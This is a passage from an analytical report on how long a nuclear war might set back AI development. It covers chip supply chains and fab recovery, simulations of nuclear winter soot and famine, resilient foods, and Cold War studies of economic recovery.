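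EUV lithography would be the hardest step to replace. The Dutch company ASML builds its machines with mirrors and lasers from Germany and light sources developed in California, so a war could stop production even if the Netherlands were not attacked. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to Parallel's *Semiconductors Market Research Report*, which cites the company's annual report.

A wafer then spends about three months or more in the fab, so even a fab that restarted perfectly would deliver no chips at first. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips, comes from separate fabs. More than 20 significant companies made computer memory in the 1990s, but only three main ones remain: Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. These counts come from *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank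 in Washington.

Finally, packaging joins the processor and its memory on one base. Nearly every major AI chip uses a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS. *Fab Tracker Q226* (2026), an equipment supplier's list of chip factories, forecasts that the shortage of CoWoS capacity will last until 2028. But packaging involves larger and simpler patterns than the processor, and Intel already offers a competing process, so a surviving chipmaker could replace CoWoS sooner than it could replace a leading fab.

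### Where the leading fabs are

TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, by CNAS's estimate, but it is no longer the only company with the newest technology. Chipmakers label newer generations with smaller numbers, such as 2 nanometers (nm) after 3 nm, though the numbers no longer correspond to a real measurement. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026*.

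TSMC is also building fabs outside Taiwan. Its first fab in Arizona makes 4 nm chips, and its second should begin high-volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). *Fab Tracker Q226* lists a 3 nm fab in Japan for 2028 and a plant for older chips in Dresden that should start up in late 2027. It also lists Samsung's fab in Texas for the end of 2026 and a 2 nm fab run by Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, for 2027. But 13 of the nearly 20 plants TSMC is developing are in Taiwan.

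The research firm TrendForce expects Taiwan's share of advanced chip production to fall to about 55 percent by 2030, according to SemiMedia. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductors Power the Modern World* cites a projection that the United States will have 28 percent of capacity for chips below 10 nm by 2032. A war around Taiwan would therefore do less damage to chip production in the 2030s than in 2026, but a large nuclear exchange might not, because much of the new capacity is in the United States.

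China has the most complete chip industry outside this network of allies, but it makes few advanced AI chips. The estimate cited by the Hudson Institute puts the 2026 output of Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or about 1 to 2 percent of American output. Huawei's newest chip is still weaker than Nvidia's H100 from 2022. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, produces 7 nm and 5 nm chips without EUV machines and aims to make five times as many by 2028, according to *Fab Tracker Q226*. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* reports progress in Chinese high-bandwidth memory and says the developer Zhipu has trained a model on domestic chips. Sanctions have given Chinese firms practice working without foreign suppliers, but their fabs still use many imported machines that need foreign parts.

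### How fabs have recovered from accidents

Fabs have stopped many times because of earthquakes, fires and power cuts.

| Event | Fab | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake, Japan, March 2011 | Renesas, Naka | 12 weeks to first production, over 6 months to full supply |
| 13-minute power cut, Japan, June 2019 | Kioxia, Yokkaichi | About 1 month |
| Winter storm, Texas, February 2021 | Samsung, Austin | About 6 weeks |
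| Fire, Japan, March 2021 | Renesas, Naka | 4 weeks to first production, 14 weeks to full output |
| Earthquake, Taiwan, April 2024 | TSMC, several fabs | Over 70% of machines within 10 hours, all within 3 days |

A power cut lasting minutes can set production back by weeks because it ruins wafers in the middle of processing and leaves machines contaminated or out of adjustment. The 2024 earthquake did much less harm because TSMC had designed its fabs for earthquakes and kept most of its power. All of these companies could call on suppliers and outside engineers. At Naka in 2011, up to 2,500 people a day helped with repairs, many of them from carmakers that needed the chips. After a nuclear war, the same repairs would take longer and might have to wait for power.

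### Shortages without destroyed fabs

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 lasted about three years although no fab had suffered lasting damage. Carmakers canceled orders early in the pandemic and found the capacity taken when they wanted it back. CNAS puts the cost to the car industry at $210 billion in 2021 alone. Chipmakers could not expand quickly, partly because some of their machines took 24 to 30 months to arrive. When they did expand, they built too much, lost money and cut investment in 2023 and 2024. Those cuts contributed to the shortage of AI chips in 2026. After a nuclear war, chipmakers would find demand even harder to predict, so they might not build fabs at all unless a government promised to buy the chips.

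The helium shortage caused by the Iran war began when the Strait of Hormuz closed in February 2026 and worsened when Iranian strikes damaged Qatar's main plant in March. By October, spot prices had tripled and American exports had risen 70 percent, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. Taiwan was especially exposed because, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026), it had bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025.

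A chemist told Marketplace in November that she had not heard of any plant closing. One American chipmaker reported that a supplier was rationing its helium, while SK Hynix saw "almost no chance" of being affected. Fabs switched suppliers within months. By July, the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

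It is unclear how long the helium shortage will last. Qatar expects repairs to take at least three years, but a consultant quoted in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) thought the shortage would probably end at once if the strait reopened. Both could be right if part of Qatar's output would be enough to end the shortage.

Energy prices did not stop chip production either. TSMC used about 8 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, but Epoch AI calculated that the company spent less than 3 percent of its revenue on that power. Electricity prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production.

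Outbidding other buyers would help chipmakers much less after a large nuclear exchange that stopped the ships carrying helium and gas to Asia. Governments might also keep materials for themselves. China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July, according to *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears* (Hsiao, 2026). The United States could not have drawn on its federal helium reserve, which it sold in 2024.

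### Estimates of the setback

People disagree sharply about how long it would take to recover from the loss of Taiwan's fabs. One online commenter, who gave no calculation, thought a war could easily set chipmaking back ten years or more because the supply chain is so complex. Another replied, also without a calculation, that this was misinformed because TSMC has fabs outside Taiwan and governments would use emergency powers to speed up rebuilding.

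*Can the U.S. and China deny AI?*, the model of military strikes on AI compute discussed earlier, is closer to the second view. It assumes that losing the few leading chip and packaging plants would remove more than 90 percent of future compute "for years," even if ASML and the memory makers survived. The two commenters may also have been thinking of different kinds of damage.

### If fabs survive but lose their suppliers

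If a large exchange spared East Asia, most leading fabs would be intact but short of fuel, gases, chemicals and parts. They could restart within weeks or months of getting these back. Restarting would be harder the longer they stood idle, because without power, clean rooms lose their filtered air, pumps corrode and chemicals spoil.

Spare parts could become the main problem. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could trade with each other for wafers, photoresist and many kinds of machines, but not for every part of an EUV machine. About 300 of these machines are in use worldwide, so engineers could keep some running by taking parts from others. Their equipment would already be worn if war came during a boom like that of 2026, when TSMC was delaying maintenance to increase production, according to CNAS.

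A reasonable guess is that production would resume within six months to two years if Asian trade and fuel supplies recovered quickly. At first, output would be well below the old level. If those supplies stayed cut off for many years, chipmakers would have to rebuild much of the equipment even though the buildings were undamaged.

### If fabs are destroyed but toolmakers survive

A war around Taiwan could destroy TSMC's main fabs while leaving the toolmakers in Europe, Japan and the United States unharmed. Building a new fab takes two to four years and sometimes longer, mainly because of the clean rooms, according to CNAS. In October 2026, TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in southern Taiwan, which should start production less than two years later, in the first half of 2028 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than four years from announcement to production. The difference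 suggests how much time experienced builders and nearby suppliers can save.

The supply of EUV machines would probably not delay AI chips for long. If an advanced wafer needs about 20 EUV exposures, one machine can process about 60,000 wafers a year, so five could print the 280,000 wafers of processors estimated above. Memory, networking chips and spare capacity would multiply the number of machines needed several times, but probably not far beyond what ASML sells in a year.

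Governments could also redirect existing fabs to AI chips. Smartphones and other products have historically used far more of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity than AI has, and Samsung and Intel could divert some of theirs. Chip designers would first have to adapt their designs to the new fab's manufacturing process. With emergency funding and few permit delays, AI chip production might return to a useful level in two to three years and approach its prewar level in four to six.

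### If the toolmakers are destroyed

A large exchange that reached the Netherlands, Germany and the United States could destroy both ASML and its main suppliers. ASML delivered its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, but chips made with EUV did not reach the mass market until 2019. Copying a known design would be faster than inventing it, as long as drawings and experienced engineers survived. But hardly anyone outside one German company has the equipment and skills to make the mirrors. Chinese engineers reportedly finished a prototype EUV machine in 2025, but it had not yet made working chips. Replacing EUV machines after such a war therefore seems likely to take a decade or more.

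Chipmaking could continue without new EUV machines. Nikon and Canon in Japan make older types of lithography machines, and SMIC has made 7 nm chips without EUV by using repeated exposures, though this costs more and causes more defects. If Japan survived, the loss of ASML might set chips back several generations without stopping production.

The delay would be longest if the Japanese and American toolmakers were lost too, since American companies make many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an older essay by Gwern, argued that if every fab were destroyed, people could only make chips by hand in small quantities. A war would probably leave some older fabs standing, but survivors would still lack the scale to build a leading one. The cost of a leading fab rose from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to a planned $26 billion by 2015, and a fab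 that expensive needs far more customers than a small or poor group of survivors could provide.

### Making AI with older chips

Many fabs that could not make a current AI chip could make one from an earlier generation. The table compares three Nvidia chips on the task of training a model as large as the biggest version of Llama 3 in 90 days. The calculation assumes that training takes 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the published figure for that version, and that the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed.

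| | H100 | A100 | V100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2022 | 2020 | 2017 |
| Manufacturing generation | 4 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm |
| Chips needed | 12,000 | 39,000 | 98,000 |
| Power for the chips alone | 9 MW | 16 MW | 29 MW |
| Electricity for the chips at 11 cents per kWh | $2 million | $4 million | $7 million |

The V100s would use more than three times as much electricity as the H100s, but the chips would cost far more than the power. At rough peacetime prices of $30,000 for an H100 and $10,000 for a V100, the H100s would cost about $370 million and the V100s nearly $1 billion. Linking eight times as many chips would also be harder.

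Fabs do not need EUV machines to make 12 nm chips, and fabs of roughly that generation operate in the United States, Ireland, China, Taiwan and South Korea. Survivors could also improve on the V100's design. Its predecessor, the P100, came from nearly the same manufacturing generation but was about six times slower at this kind of arithmetic because it lacked the V100's special circuits. Designers today know many more such improvements.

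Older fabs could still make chips for running models. Google's first AI chip, introduced in 2015, was a 28 nm chip that could run models but not train them. Its memory is too slow to run today's large language models well, so a modern replacement would need a better memory design.

The forum post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that chips a quarter as efficient are still worth using to run models if power costs less than a quarter as much. When chips are scarce, they can be worth using even if power isn't that cheap. Doing an H100's work on chips a quarter as efficient would raise the yearly electricity bill from about $1,000 to $4,000, still well below the $15,000 a year it cost to rent an H100 before the war.

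One surviving 12 nm fab could add the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s a year if it processed 20,000 wafers a month and got 40 working V100-class chips from each. That is about 7 percent of Stanford HAI's estimate of the world total. But each year's output would need nearly 3 gigawatts of new power for the chips alone, along with large amounts of fast memory and packaging. Shortages of these would probably limit the number of useful chips long before the fab did.

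### How quickly the stock would recover

New chips would replace lost ones quickly only if most chip production survived. According to CNAS, the output of AI compute was more than tripling each year in 2026. If output tripled steadily until the war, the yearly rate of production at that point would be about 1.1 (ln 3) times the existing stock.

Suppose that 10 percent of the stock survives and output stays at 5 percent of its pre-war rate. Factories add about 5.5 percent of the pre-war stock each year. If no chips fail, replacing the missing 90 percent takes about 16 years. If 9 percent fail each year, as in the earlier estimate from Meta's data, the stock levels off at about 60 percent of its pre-war size, when failures equal new production. For the stock to recover fully, constant output would have to exceed about 8 percent of the pre-war rate.

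Growth in output would change this quickly. The table starts from the same 10 percent of stock and 5 percent of output.

| Yearly growth in output | Years to regain the old stock, no failures | Years to regain the old stock, 9% failing yearly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | Never |
| 10% | 10 | 13 |
| 20% | 8 | 9 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 100% | 4 | 4 |

Any years without production add to the time needed to rebuild the stock of chips. If fabs stood idle for two years and then resumed full pre-war output, the stock would return to its pre-war level after about three years. If new fabs took four years to build, started at 5 percent of pre-war output and increased output by half each year, it would take nine or ten years. If only older fabs were left, and they needed two years to start and then increased output by 10 percent a year, it would take about 15 years.

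China's AI chip production in 2026 shows how hard it would be to recover from a very small base. If it alone survived, at about 2 percent of the world's pre-war rate, and never grew, the world's stock of AI chips would level off at about a quarter of its pre-war size. If production grew fivefold, as SMIC plans for its advanced chips, and then held steady, the stock would take about 18 years to return to its pre-war size.

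The power supply would also have to grow. Replacing 90 percent of the prewar stock with H100s would take about 11 gigawatts for the chips alone. With V100-class chips it would take about 37 gigawatts, so a country that depended on older fabs could run short of electricity well before it matched the world's prewar compute.

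## How severe nuclear winter would be and who could still eat

Chip factories, power stations and data centers can run only if their workers have food. After a large nuclear exchange, harvests would depend on how much soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere and how long it blocked sunlight. The main climate simulations of an all-out war between the United States and Russia start with 150 million metric tons of soot, enough to cut the calories from the world's main crops by about 90 percent. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, studied a smaller war and found that very little soot would rise high enough to cool the planet for long.

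### From burning cities to failed harvests

A warhead starts fires with its heat, and its blast starts more by breaking gas pipes and wiring. The soot that affects the climate is the product of six numbers:

S = N × A × F × b × e × h

N is the number of fires, A is the area each one burns, and F is the fuel per unit of area. b is the fraction of the fuel that burns, e is the fraction of burned fuel that becomes soot, and h is the fraction of the soot that rises above the weather.

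Suppose 1,000 fires each cover 100 square kilometers with 10 kilograms of fuel per square meter. If half the fuel burns and 2 percent of that becomes soot, the fires produce 10 million tons of soot. Eight million tons stay aloft if 80 percent of the soot rises above the weather, but only half a million if 5 percent does. These inputs are invented, but they show how errors multiply. If four of the six numbers could each be half or double the best guess, the highest possible result would be 256 times the lowest, although all four are unlikely to be off in the same direction.

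How long soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. Rain washes it out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere it can stay up for years. Soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, and the warm air carries it higher. With less sunlight reaching the ground, the land cools and rainfall declines. Crops then die of frost or fail to ripen before autumn.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes gaps in knowledge at every step. Researchers have mapped the fuel in forests much better than the fuel in cities, and old city fires may be a poor guide to how modern buildings would burn. They do not know how well rubble burns, how much firefighters could still do, or how much of the rising soot would be washed out by rain.

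### The climate after 150 million tons of soot

*Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) simulates a war in which the two countries use 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each against urban areas. An earlier study had estimated that this war would produce 180 million tons of soot, which the paper rounds down to 150 million. The simulation adds the soot to the air just below the stratosphere over both countries during one week in May, then uses a climate model to calculate the effects.

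The soot covered most of the Northern Hemisphere within a week and reached the Southern Hemisphere within two. For the first six months, the ground received only 30 to 40 percent of its normal sunlight. A year after the war, the world was 9.5°C colder on average. By comparison, the last ice age was about 5°C colder than today. Summer temperatures were below freezing in much of the Northern Hemisphere. The world was still about 6°C colder than normal in the sixth year, and sunlight took about ten years to recover. Cold oceans and extra sea ice kept temperatures slightly below normal for up to 15 years.

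Coupe and colleagues compared this run with a 2007 run in a different climate model. In the older model, soot particles stayed the same size, and the amount aloft took 4.6 years to fall to 37 percent of its starting level. In the newer one, particles stuck together and fell sooner, which cut that time to 3.5 years. The larger particles also blocked more light while they lasted, so the newer model simulated colder early years and a faster recovery.

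The two models' cooling estimates are close, but both runs began with the same amount of soot already high in the air, so the match is not evidence about how much soot fires would send there. Coupe and colleagues also left out organic carbon, another part of smoke, which could shorten the time soot stays up.

A war using 4,400 warheads is an extreme case. Russia and the United States had about 3,570 deployed in early 2026, so they would have to bring some out of storage, and many of the warheads would probably be aimed at missile silos and bases instead of cities. But using fewer warheads would not reduce the soot in proportion. In published scenarios for a war between India and Pakistan, 250 warheads of 100 kilotons produce 37 million tons of soot and 500 produce only 47 million, presumably because the places with the most fuel burn first.

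### The dispute over how high the soot would rise

Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos (2018) simulated both the fires and the climate effects of a war in which India and Pakistan use 100 bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tons of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometers, where weather removed it. Global cooling was slight and became statistically undetectable after five years. When the team skipped the fire simulation and put 5 million tons of soot directly into the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, they got about as much cooling as other groups had. The disagreement between the groups is therefore mostly about the fires, not about how the climate would respond to the soot.

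Robock, Toon and Bardeen, who had all worked on the 150-million-ton simulation, objected in a 2019 comment that the Los Alamos team had based its fire on a suburb of Atlanta, which holds much less fuel than a dense South Asian city, and that the fire never grew into a firestorm. Reisner and colleagues replied with new runs that used more fuel and still found that little soot rose high. In 2020, Wagman and colleagues at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, reached a conclusion between the two. In their simulations, soot from lightly built areas stayed low, but fires in areas with dense fuel could send soot high enough to cool the climate.

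Real fires give some support to each side. In 2017, smoke from a forest fire in British Columbia started at about 12 kilometers and rose above 20 within weeks as the sun heated it, according to Coupe and colleagues. This shows that sunlight can lift soot that is already high enough. But the largest recent wildfire plumes held at most about 20,000 tons of soot, and 150 million tons is 7,500 times as much. In 1991, smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait rose only a few kilometers, although it came from hundreds of separate fires rather than one mass fire.

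*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) traces the dispute to where the scientists work. Ross, a historian, points out that university and civilian government scientists have generally found severe cooling, while weapons laboratories, which benefit from spending on nuclear arms, have played it down. He adds that the laboratories do not collaborate with the civilian groups, who learn of the laboratories' work from conferences and publications. Some of the civilian scientists also have a motive, since they hope their findings will discourage nuclear attacks. These motives are a good reason to want an independent check, but they are not evidence of how high soot would rise.

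The Los Alamos result applies more to a limited exchange than a large one. A 100-kiloton warhead sets fire to a much larger area than a 15-kiloton bomb, and larger fires tend to lift their smoke higher. If a large exchange produced 180 million tons of soot and only 5 percent stayed up, that would be 9 million tons, nearly twice what other groups expect from the war that Los Alamos studied. Even skeptics should therefore accept that a large exchange could cause a food crisis. However, nobody has shown with a detailed simulation of the fires that 150 million tons would reach the stratosphere.

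### The National Academies report and the UN panel

Congress ordered the National Academies report to settle how much is known. The committee ran no models of its own, and according to Ross it largely avoided judging which group was more credible. It found broad agreement that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet substantially. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how people and economies would respond.

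The committee proposed four wars for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It thought countries were more likely to use about half their arsenals than all of them. If each warhead produced as much soot as in the 150-million-ton case, 2,000 warheads on cities would produce about 68 million tons. If half of them hit silos and bases in open country, the total might be closer to 34 million. The presenters at the report's launch urged researchers to study the range of possible outcomes more and extreme cases less, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. The National Academies also want rival teams to run the same cases in their own models, which could show whether the teams disagree about fuel, fire behavior or rain.

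In December 2024, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists to assess the effects of nuclear war, from climate to economics. The UN last made such a study in 1988. The panel's report is due in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes the panel's consultation with governments and outside experts in April 2026. Another session was scheduled for September. In November, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) still described the work as under way.

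Some recent research applies existing estimates of crop losses to new problems. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* calculates how much of a New Zealand city's food could be grown in and around it if trade stopped. Ross mentions a project in Austria modeling food shortages after nuclear war. Neither addresses how much soot would rise.

### From cooling to famine

The most detailed estimate of famine comes from a 2022 study that simulated the climate with six amounts of soot and used the results in models of fisheries and of four crops: corn, rice, soybeans and wheat. The study then calculated how many calories each country would have in the second year after the war.

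With 5 million tons of soot, the world's cropland cooled by up to 1.5°C, and calories from the four crops fell by an average of 7 percent over five years. Even that would be the largest drop since global records began in 1961. With 150 million tons, cropland cooled by almost 15°C, and crop calories were down about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. Fish catches fell much less, but wild sea fish supply only about half a percent of the world's calories.

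The table assumes that half of the grain normally used as animal feed goes to people instead. "Fed" means receiving 1,911 kilocalories a day, the study's minimum. The last column is calculated from the study's figures, assuming that food could move freely between countries and that households still wasted a fifth of it.

| Soot (million tons) | Warheads on cities | Killed directly | Without food in year 2, no trade | Share fed, no trade | Share fed, full trade |
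|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million | 96% | 100% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million | 86% | 100% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kt | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 79% | 100% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kt | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 69% | 87% |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kt | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 63% | 77% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kt | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 20% | 28% |

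Trade would save the most lives in the middle cases. With 27 million tons of soot, the world would still grow just enough food for everyone, but 1.4 billion people would go without food if each country kept its own harvest. With 150 million tons, there would be too little food for trade to help most people. Governments might well ban exports, since the cold would hit major exporters such as Russia and the United States especially hard. Ending the food trade would be dangerous even without cooling, because about 5 percent of the world's people, or 350 million, depend on it by the study's figures.

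Animal feed is the largest food reserve in a moderate nuclear winter, because most corn and soybeans go to livestock. With 16 million tons of soot, the food available in the United States would fall by 46 percent if farmers kept their animals as usual, but would hardly change if half of the feed grain went to people. With 150 million tons, the feed crops would fail too, so giving feed grain to people would make almost no difference.

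Stored food would delay hunger. The study assumes that people eat all of it in the first year. Strict rationing from the start could make it last into the second, but the worst harvests would come in the third and fourth.

*Extinction of the human species* gives the often quoted totals of over 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. These are results for particular scenarios, not forecasts. Some of the study's assumptions make them too high, because it does not subtract people killed by the war itself or allow for farmers switching to hardier crops. But it also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, damage to ports and roads, and stronger ultraviolet light from a thinner ozone layer, all of which would make famine worse.

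A nuclear war could cause starvation even without a nuclear winter. Stoutland and colleagues describe a 1987 computer model in which an attack on key American industries, such as oil refining, led transport and energy supplies to break down and most of the population to starve. If the cooling were only mild, that would therefore help countries outside the war more reliably than the combatants.

### Resilient foods

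Resilient foods are those people could produce with little sunlight or in the cold. Some are ordinary crops grown in new places, such as potatoes or wheat in parts of the tropics that had become too cold for rice. Seaweed grows quickly in dim, cool water. Factories could also turn wood into sugar, or grow edible bacteria on natural gas or on hydrogen made with electricity.

*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from such foods for the 150-million-ton case. It lists the condition of industry, energy supplies and trade as major uncertainties. These matter because a country whose factories, ports and power stations still work can scale up these foods much faster than one that has lost them. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* makes the harsher assumption that New Zealand loses all trade, and it leaves out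 stocks of food awaiting export. It proposes planting more frost-resistant crops, which is much simpler than building factories.

The main weakness of all these plans is how long they take. Farmers need seed for the new crops before the next planting season, and seaweed farms need ropes, boats and people who know the work. Stored food could run out before factories for sugar or bacterial protein were built, unless engineers could convert existing paper mills and breweries. If governments had prepared before the war, far more people could survive than the 2022 study estimates.

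Producing some resilient foods would compete with data centers for electricity. If a fifth of the electricity used to grow bacteria on hydrogen ended up as food energy, a minimum diet for one person would take about 460 watts of continuous power. The 11 megawatts needed to run and cool 10,000 H100-equivalents could then feed about 24,000 people instead. This trade-off exists only where there are factories to make such food, so a region with spare hydroelectric power and no way to turn it into food could run AI chips without reducing the food supply.

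### Food as a rival to AI development

In a severe nuclear winter, surviving data centers could stand idle for five to ten years. Their staff would need little food, but governments would want diesel for tractors and trucks, ships for grain, and electricians for water pumps, cold stores and food factories. Governments could use any data centers they kept running to help forecast the weather or plan rationing, and existing models would be enough for much of that work.

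If famine delayed rebuilding by 7 years, every later level of AI would arrive 7 years later. In the earlier example, rebuilding took 5 years and progress then ran at half speed, so a level of AI that had been 4 years away was delayed by 9 years. A 7-year famine before rebuilding would increase that delay to 16 years. The added delay would be shorter if one region could feed itself and keep its industry going, and much longer if the famine ended in collapse.

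If the war produced 5 million tons of soot or less, food would not be a major obstacle for most countries outside it. They could make up for lost harvests by diverting animal feed to people, and the pace of AI development would again depend on chips, power and money.

If the war put between 16 and 47 million tons of soot into the atmosphere, AI development would depend on whether countries kept trading. The shipping and payment systems that could supply Asia with grain could also supply its chip factories with chemicals and machine parts. Governments that banned food exports would probably hoard fuel and industrial materials too, so chipmaking countries that import much of their food would face both hunger and idle factories.

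If the estimate of 150 million tons is right, most countries could not start rebuilding AI until harvests recovered, so people who expect a delay of one to five years would have to add that time to the length of the famine. If Los Alamos is right about large wars as well as small ones, people who expect a halt of decades could not cite famine caused by cooling. They would have to rely on the destruction itself and on broken supply chains, and explain why undamaged countries could not repair them sooner. People who think the answer depends on whether industrial society survives would have to concede that, with mild cooling, industry would probably survive somewhere.

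## How fast economies recover from nuclear attack

If enough people could eat, the pace of AI development would then depend on how quickly the economy recovered. Cold War studies of recovery in the United States are still relevant, even though they did not consider AI, because a country that cannot repair its oil refineries is unlikely to build chip factories.

### The Cold War studies

Hill (1987), in *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery*, reviewed this research for the US government at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The central idea of the research came from Winter, a Rand Corporation researcher, who in 1963 described recovery as a race to rebuild factories and restore production before survivors use up their stored goods.

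Suppose a country has six months' worth of stocks, and its surviving industry can produce 40 percent of what it needs. If production rises by 5 percentage points a month, it meets all needs after a year, and covering the shortfall until then uses about four months' worth of stocks. If production rises by only 2 points a month, the stocks run out in about the 13th month, when production still covers less than two thirds of needs.

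Many studies examined whether the United States would win this race, and the table shows six of them. The first three results come from accounts by Hill and by Stoutland and colleagues, who also describe the study from the Cato Institute, a think tank. The other two studies are *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and *Nuclear Crash* (1987), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study by Sastry, Romm and Tsipis.

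| Study | Attack on the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1968 | 1,000 warheads of 1 megaton | 64% of people survive, and output could reach 56% of its old level in the first year |
| Dresch and Baum, 1973 | 500 megatons in total | Output returns to 80% of its old level within nine years |
| Federal Preparedness Agency, 1978 | 1,200 warheads, two thirds of them on civilian targets | Enough capacity overall, but severe shortages make recovery very unlikely |
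| OTA, 1979 | 10 missiles on oil refineries | About two thirds of refining capacity lost |
| Cato Institute, 1982 | Several kinds of nuclear war | Perhaps 40 or 50 years, if recovery is possible |
| MIT, 1987 | 239 warheads on the energy industry | Output falls by more than half in a year and stays low for decades |

Accounts of Dresch and Baum's result differ. Hill reports that output could return to its pre-attack level within a decade after the heavier attacks they modeled, while Sastry and colleagues report that full recovery could take up to 15 years. Dresch and Baum described their estimates as upper limits on what recovery could achieve.

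Hill concluded in his summary that nobody had made a definitive quantitative estimate of recovery, and that the favorable results held only if economic institutions kept working. He is sometimes cited as more optimistic than this. Stoutland and colleagues, for example, report that he expected recovery from even a large exchange within a few years.

In *The Effects of Nuclear War*, OTA wrote that the refinery attack would leave most workers and equipment unharmed and that the economy would eventually recover, although Stoutland and colleagues write that OTA considered full recovery "beyond" calculation. OTA was less sure about recovery from a large attack on military and economic targets, which would depend on whether survivors could organize themselves. After an attack on military targets alone, it expected the main task to be ending disruption rather than rebuilding the economy.

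### How the MIT model works

Sastry and colleagues used a computer model that Pugh-Roberts Associates, a consulting firm, had built for the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The model divides the economy into 14 sectors and recalculates hundreds of variables as conditions change. Unlike most earlier models, it allows supply to differ from demand. A shortage in one sector can therefore reduce output in another, which then has less to invest in ending the original shortage.

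The attack on the energy industry destroyed only 8 percent of the country's manufacturing capacity and killed about 8 percent of its people. But it left transport almost without fuel, which cut factories off from their materials and caused the famine mentioned earlier. Nearly 60 percent of the population died within two years. Even in the most favorable runs, output later settled at less than a third of its pre-war level.

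The first months mattered most. In a test of a different attack, which destroyed 40 percent of the population and of industry, the researchers varied how long a transport shortage held back the rest of the economy. Output stayed at about a quarter of its old level for 25 years when the shortage did so for a year to 18 months, and at about a tenth when it did so for three years. By the time transport recovered, people had starved and the economy had used up its stocks.

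The study's best-known prediction, that survivors could live at near-medieval levels for decades, is harder to accept. If 40 percent of the population survived and produced 30 percent of prewar output, output per person would be three quarters of its prewar level. That would be a severe depression, though many people could still be much poorer than the average. Sastry and colleagues advised readers to trust the model's trends more than its exact numbers. They also thought many people would move to farming regions instead of starving in cities, which would save lives but reduce industrial output further.

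According to the most pessimistic study in the table, the United States could probably rebuild after an attack with two or three dozen warheads, but two or three hundred would break the national economy into regional ones. The study is therefore consistent with the optimistic ones in finding recovery likely after a limited exchange.

### How one lost industry can stop the others

Most of the earlier studies used input-output models, which record how much each industry needs from every other industry. The table shows an invented economy with three industries.

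| | Used by fuel industry | Used by transport | Used by factories | Left for households | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 0 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Transport | 2 | 0 | 20 | 8 | 30 |
| Factory goods | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Each unit of factory goods takes 0.1 units of fuel and 0.2 units of transport. Each unit of transport takes 0.2 units of fuel, and each unit of fuel takes 0.1 units of transport. If a war destroys the whole fuel industry, transport and factories stop too, even if every truck and machine survives.

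Now suppose the war destroys three quarters of the fuel industry and nothing else, and the government gives all remaining fuel and transport to industry. If F is fuel output and G is factory output, the economy needs 0.2G + 0.1F units of transport. The fuel must supply both factories and transport:

F = 0.1G + 0.2(0.2G + 0.1F), so G = 7F

With 5 units of fuel left, factories can make only 35 units of goods. The war has destroyed 15 of the economy's 150 units of capacity, or 10 percent, but households receive 35 units instead of 112, a loss of nearly 70 percent.

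The same equation also gives reasons for optimism, because each unit of fuel production that engineers restore allows factories to make seven more units of goods. If factories and transport can halve the fuel they use per unit of output, factory production rises from 35 units to about 71 without any refinery repairs. According to one study in Hill's review, investing $295 million, at the prices of the time, in four food-processing industries would let the post-war American economy support 49 million more people.

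### Why the studies disagree

An input-output model treats everything within a sector as interchangeable, so a model with 15 sectors, like one of Dresch and Baum's, can miss the loss of a small industry that others cannot do without. Researchers who studied aluminum found that even a 367-sector model hid the problem, because some essential inputs cost very little. The same weakness would be worse for AI chips. Photoresist is a tiny part of the chip industry's spending, but a fab cannot print a chip without it.

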